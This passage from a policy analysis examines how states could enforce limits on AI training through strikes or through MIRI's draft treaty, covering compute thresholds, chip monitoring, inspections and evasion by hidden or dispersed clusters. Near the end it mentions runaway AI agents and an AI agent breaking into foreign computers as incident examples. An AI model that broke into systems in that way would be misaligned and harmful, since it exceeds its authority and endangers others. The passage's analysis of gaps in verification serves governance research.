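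To gain more than a few weeks, the attacker would have to find and destroy the checkpoint or most of the other chips. Finding the checkpoint would require extraordinarily good intelligence, and the file is easy to copy. Destroying most of the other chips would mean attacking much of the national stock after promising to act only against a training run, so the target country would have every reason to treat that promise as false.

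A cabinet might also have only days to weigh disputed estimates of the run's size before deciding. If it let the deadline pass, its threat would lose credibility. It could also face the same choice again soon, because a cluster that takes 145 days per run can start two or three runs a year.

### Acting on a stock trigger

A stock trigger allows more time for argument and diplomacy, but it would require a much larger attack, because destroying a single project would barely reduce the national total. The deterring state would have to hit chips that belonged to many companies and served much of the economy. The Chinese complaint about civilian infrastructure would apply far more to such an attack than to a strike on one laboratory.

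The attacker would also have no obvious moment to act. It would have to explain to its allies why it went to war this month over growth it had accepted for years, and it might have mistaken ordinary commercial growth for a weapons project.

One attack would not keep the stock below the limit for long. Suppose the example state reaches the limit of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, loses 90% of them, and keeps building at the pace assumed above. It would reach the limit again after about eight months. If the attacker destroyed 90% each time, the next crossing would come five months later, and the one after that in less than four, because the state adds chips at an increasing rate. Enforcing a stock limit by strikes alone therefore leads towards the sustained destruction in the strike model. Attacking the chip supply would lengthen the intervals between strikes, but it would also damage other countries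 that depend on the same factories.

An equal limit would be even harder to enforce because the United States, with its much larger chip stock, would cross it first, and China would have to carry out the threat. The strike model's author considers a pre-emptive Chinese attack almost infeasible. China would have more targets to destroy, and its military is less able to operate far from home. An attack on the American supply chain would also cut off many of China's chip imports. American leaders could reach the same conclusion, and the threat would then fail MIRI's condition that the rival believes the deterring state can carry it out.

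The author suggests that a nuclear-armed state with no AI industry of its own could try to strengthen its position by threatening both American and Chinese projects before either succeeded. Because that state would have no AI data centres to destroy, any American or Chinese retaliation would have to target something else.

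## A draft agreement that limits training runs and gathers chips under monitoring

A state that enforces either trigger alone needs spies and satellites to detect a crossing, and force to respond to it. A treaty could replace some of this with inspections. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues drafted one for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025). Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers knew how to build it safely.

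The draft avoids the circularity that Abecassis found in MAIM's threats and inspections, because states accept inspections when they join. The threat of force then backs up an existing agreement.

### What the draft limits

| Activity | Rule |
|---|---|
| Training run of up to 10^22 FLOP | Free of any oversight |
| Training run of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Needs approval from inspectors, with monitoring |
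| Training run above 10^24 FLOP | Banned |
| Further training, above 10^23 FLOP, of a model older than the agreement | Banned |
| Keeping more than 16 H100-equivalents together | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

These limits are very low. California's law starts to apply at 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft's cap of 10^24 on training runs. DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24 by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows what size of run is dangerous, and because better algorithms will let a run of any given size produce a more capable model. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and MIRI's *Summary* compares them to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory.

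An international technical body would administer the limits. Its director could tighten them immediately in an emergency, but after 30 days the change would need the consent of an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China. Revising a threshold this way is far easier than having one rival announce a lower red line and hope the other believes it.

The draft also settles some counting questions that two governments could dispute. A developer counts operations either in the number format it used or as their 16-bit equivalent, whichever gives the higher total, so switching formats cannot reduce the count. The draft defines one H100-equivalent as 990 trillion 16-bit operations per second. It has no explicit rule for adding up successive stages of training, whereas California does. Splitting a run to avoid the limit would still be difficult, because inspectors must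 approve each stage above 10^22 FLOP and would see which model it started from.

### Why it needs control of the chips as well

A ban on large training runs does little if states keep unmonitored data centres. The example state's cluster of 200,000 H100-equivalents would pass 10^24 FLOP in about three and a half hours, long before a foreign intelligence service could notice. Controlling the chips is meant to leave a cheating state with only clusters that are too large to hide or too small to breach the limit quickly.

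The table shows how long clusters of different sizes would need, assuming 8-bit numbers and 50% utilisation, as Scher and colleagues do. The last column gives their target for bringing clusters of each size under monitoring once the agreement takes effect.

| H100-equivalents in the cluster | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP | Under monitoring by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 1 |
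| 10,000 | 28 hours | 117 days | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 3.2 years | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | 32 years | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | 200 years | Year 2 |

Someone who hid 1,000 chips could break the ban within two weeks but would need more than three years to match a training run at California's threshold. Doing that within a few months would take about 10,000 chips, and the team thinks intelligence services can probably find data centres that big. Finding 1,000 chips is uncertain, and finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

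The low run limit also gives early warning. If inspectors catch the example state's cluster passing 10^24 FLOP on the first day, almost all of the 145 days it needs to reach 10^27 remain. A run-size trigger enforced from abroad can't be set that low, because many AI companies would cross it and the deterring state would detect few of them.

Better algorithms would weaken both controls. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, one H100 could do the work of today's 16 after about two and a half years, and inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers. The draft therefore also bans research that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. This ban is the hardest part to verify, since a few people with ordinary equipment could break it. The team hopes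 that interviews, auditors and whistleblowers will be enough, and notes that probably only hundreds of people are critical to frontier development.

### Telling inference from training

Owners could keep their chips and continue running existing models for customers if inspectors could confirm that the chips were not training new models. The methods include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would also declare what their chips were doing, and inspectors could rerun some of the declared jobs to check the results. If these methods did not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off. Under a unilateral red line, by contrast, the accuser has to decide whether doubtful evidence justifies an attack.

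The most useful physical difference between training and inference is how much data must pass between chips. With the algorithms of 2025, training requires far more, so inspectors could require slow connections between groups of chips. In the earlier example, 13 H100s can run a model with a trillion weights, but training it takes at least 200 in constant communication. A data centre with fast links within each group of 13 and slow links between groups could run the model but would struggle to train it.

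Slow cables are less of an obstacle for smaller models. At 16 bytes per weight, 13 H100s have enough memory to train a model of about 65 billion weights, and methods such as DiLoCo could merge the copies trained by many such groups over slow links. Reinforcement learning makes training even harder to distinguish from inference, because most of the work in a run like INTELLECT-2 is generating attempts at problems, which is inference. An inspector who looked only at network traffic could miss most of such a run, so the declarations and reruns would matter a great deal.

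The draft is also weaker if existing models can do AI research, because checking that an old model is not helping to design its successor is much harder than checking that nobody is creating a new one. In August 2025 the team judged that existing models did not obviously contribute enough to AI research for this to matter, but warned that monitoring would become harder, perhaps impossible, the longer governments waited.

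### Gathering the chips

States would have 120 days to find every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, register it and place it under monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are, under the same owners. Smaller clusters would move into bigger facilities, and their owners would use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Moving any chips later would require 14 days' notice and approval, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. Chip factories would also be monitored, so that new chips could not be diverted before they reached a declared site.

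The 120-day deadline fits poorly with the team's own schedule, which allows two years for tracking down clusters of 16 to 100. For the first two years, rivals would have trouble telling whether a state that missed the deadline had been careless or was cheating.

Scher and colleagues do not expect governments to start with such an agreement. In their hypothetical path, the United States and China first make a joint declaration, promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and begin tracking chips at home. They then open secure channels, tell each other the location and size of their data centres once a year, and give notice of major training runs. They negotiate limits and test ways of verifying them only after these steps. This order would let each side practise checking the other's figures before an error could lead to an attack, which matters because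 public estimates of China's chip stock range from 1.8 to 4.8 million H100-equivalents.

### What happens after a suspected violation

A state that suspects another of breaking the agreement notifies it and the Executive Council. The accused has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain. If the explanation doesn't satisfy the accuser, the Council can order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. The host must let inspectors in within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. No country has to accept more than 20 such visits a year.

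If the Council needed no time to deliberate, inspectors could arrive about six days after the complaint, which is soon enough to be useful. By then the example cluster would have done about 4 × 10^25 FLOP, 40 times the limit but only 4% of a 10^27 FLOP run.

But the Council may not act so quickly, because it decides by consensus. The United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own intelligence and on Article XII of the draft, which lets any member take "Protective Actions" on credible evidence of a project aimed at superintelligence. These can go as far as sabotage and military strikes. They must be a last resort, proportionate and publicly explained, and the other members promise not to retaliate against actions that meet these conditions.

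A member does not have to prove that a project aims at superintelligence, because the draft presumes that any unauthorised development beyond the training limits does. Hiding a cluster is also a violation, so the discovery of a few thousand undeclared chips could start the process before anyone knew what they were for. This trigger would produce fewer false alarms than a limit on a state's total chip stock, because a company serving office software has little reason to conceal its data centre. But a nuclear power might break a promise not to retaliate if its data centres were attacked.

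### No limit on a state's total

The draft restricts where chips are kept and what they are used for, but it does not cap how many a state may own. The closest it comes to a cap is letting the Executive Council limit annual production of AI chips, so that nobody builds up a stock for a quick breakout. The example state could keep its million accelerators. Having no cap on ownership avoids the dispute over whether American and Chinese limits should be equal or proportional to current stocks, and it leaves the American lead in chips intact.

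The agreement also leaves a short breakout time. If the example state expelled the inspectors and converted its stock as estimated earlier, the run of 10^27 FLOP would take about 64 days. Replacing the slow cables would add time, but having the chips in fewer, larger sites might speed up the rest of the preparation. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that destroying the chips and the factories could lengthen breakout to a decade or more. They decided that this was not clearly worth the loss of existing AI services, since monitoring seems feasible and concentrated chips are easier for others to disable. A state that withdrew legally would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its clusters in that period. But the team also cites North Korea, which left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

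The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 went further by limiting both the size of each ship and each country's total tonnage. A battleship could displace at most 35,000 tons. The United States and Britain could each have 525,000 tons of battleships, enough for 15 of the largest size, and Japan could have 315,000, enough for nine. The parties gave one another inventories, and the treaty named the ships to be scrapped.

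The 1922 treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but set no limit on total cruiser tonnage. The main navies responded by building cruisers at or close to 10,000 tons, and kept adding them until a second treaty in 1930 capped total cruiser tonnage for the three largest fleets. A run-size limit without a limit on chips would similarly encourage states to train many models just below the limit and buy hardware capable of much larger runs. The 1922 treaty also had no inspections, and several Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded its tonnage limit.

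Limits on total tonnage did not prevent conversion either. The treaty allowed Japan 81,000 tons of aircraft carriers, and in the 1930s Japan also built support ships, submarine and seaplane tenders, that were designed for easy conversion into carriers. A count of carriers in 1935 would not have included these ships. Five of them became carriers between 1940 and 1944, after the treaty limits had lapsed. The navy planned about three months to convert the tender *Taigei*, but the work took almost a year, partly because an American bomb hit the ship in dock.

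The MIRI draft would deal with this better than the naval treaty did, because it covers AI chips regardless of their use. A chip used to run a customer service chatbot is as subject to inspection as one built for training. The 2015 Iran deal had a similar strength, since it limited both the uranium and the centrifuges that enriched it. However, it capped the number of centrifuges, while the draft doesn't cap the number of chips.

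### Civilian AI, hidden sites and other states

Under the draft, general-purpose models would stop improving, though customers could keep today's models and there are exemptions for areas such as medicine and self-driving cars. Any training run above 10^22 FLOP, which takes 16 H100s about a week, would need written approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. Either country could therefore block a modest experiment at the other's universities. Scher and colleagues accept that the costs to industry and financial markets would be real, but argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction would justify them. A government that thinks the chance is far smaller has little reason to agree.

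To detect secret clusters, the proposal combines many imperfect sources, including sales records, electricity use, satellite images and asylum for whistleblowers. Dispersed training is harder to deal with. A hundred sites with 16 H100s each would cost about $50 million in chips and could reach 10^24 FLOP in little more than a week, if the distance between sites did not slow training. This would be illegal, because the draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster, but inspectors would not be present at sites that each looked permissible. The ban on research into distributed training might stop the methods from improving, but those already published, such as DiLoCo, would remain available.

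Another worry is that some states might never join the agreement. MIRI replies that a coalition including the United States, China and their close allies would control almost every step in making advanced chips, and that the chips outsiders already own would wear out. Members would also get access to monitored computing, while outsiders would face trade restrictions and, if they pursued superintelligence, sabotage.

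The National Institute for Public Policy, an American defence think tank, objects to the whole approach (NIPP, 2026). It argues that arms control works by counting and capping weapons, whereas AI is a general-purpose technology in which states compete over chips, factories, talent and energy. This is a strong objection to capping national chip stocks, but a weaker one to the draft, which prohibits one use of the chips without limiting their total number. The objection still applies to verification, because inspectors looking for that use would have to examine everything else the chips do.

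### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, so some doubtful cases would need on-site inspections. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States asked for seven. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) recounts that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt and how much spying a government would tolerate, and that neither came from the science. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

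The MIRI draft provides for up to 20 challenge inspections a year and for inspectors working permanently inside data centres. Its safeguards for secrets include reviewing training data on site, forbidding inspectors to take storage devices away, and using less intrusive methods at sensitive military facilities. The less intrusive methods are probably necessary to get armed forces to agree, but a military facility is also the most natural place for a government to put a secret project.

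Daley doubts that such promises are enough. The same cluster may train commercial models, analyse intelligence and run military programmes, so an inspector who checks the size of a run could also learn how fast the state can mobilise its computing and where the bottlenecks are. Even a series of reports confirming only that each run stayed within the limit might reveal how often a laboratory experiments, especially if the other side stores them and analyses them later with better AI.

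He describes a loop in which fear of spying leads a state to restrict access, the restrictions leave more doubt, and opponents of the agreement use the doubt to demand more access. Better instruments may make this worse, because they extract more secrets from the same data. He proposes designing monitoring to reveal as little as possible beyond compliance, and letting the inspected state check what inspectors collected. Researchers have reduced such leaks in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown this would work against a hostile government.

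Daley therefore considers a weaker agreement, in which both countries declare large runs in advance and allow monitoring but could keep developing AI. Each would gain some protection against surprise without accepting a cap. He concedes that a country confident of a lasting lead would have little reason to join even this weaker agreement.

### The dialogue between Washington and Beijing

MIRI responds to doubts about political will by arguing that governments often reject a policy until a crisis or a change in public opinion makes it acceptable. The closest thing so far to a first step is the dialogue that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up when they met in Washington in September 2026. They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, with the next exchange due by November. The White House gave no starting date for the channel, and InfoCom's Greek report *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν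 σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) notes that neither the incidents that would justify using it nor the information to be shared had been specified.

US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the AI dialogue with China had begun. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping humans in command. In September he mentioned runaway AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

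Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. They promised more cooperation on AI, according to the Chinese account, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reported no major breakthrough. At the summit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports. It is unclear whether officials have held the talks due that month.

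The topics that the two governments have reportedly named do not include a limit on training runs or a count of chips. Experts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* expected a system for notifying incidents rather than a broad agreement on AI. One of them, the technology analyst Paul Triolo, said the governments would have to agree on how serious an incident, such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers, must be to require notification. Such a system would cover part of the second step in MIRI's sequence, but not the exchange of data-centre locations or the advance notice of large runs.

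Chips remain a separate and more contentious subject. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington issued rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. The rules require licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempt companies based in the United States, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. Beijing threatened countermeasures. The United States is thus trying to use its export rules to reduce the computing power available to China, while the dialogue deals with accidents.
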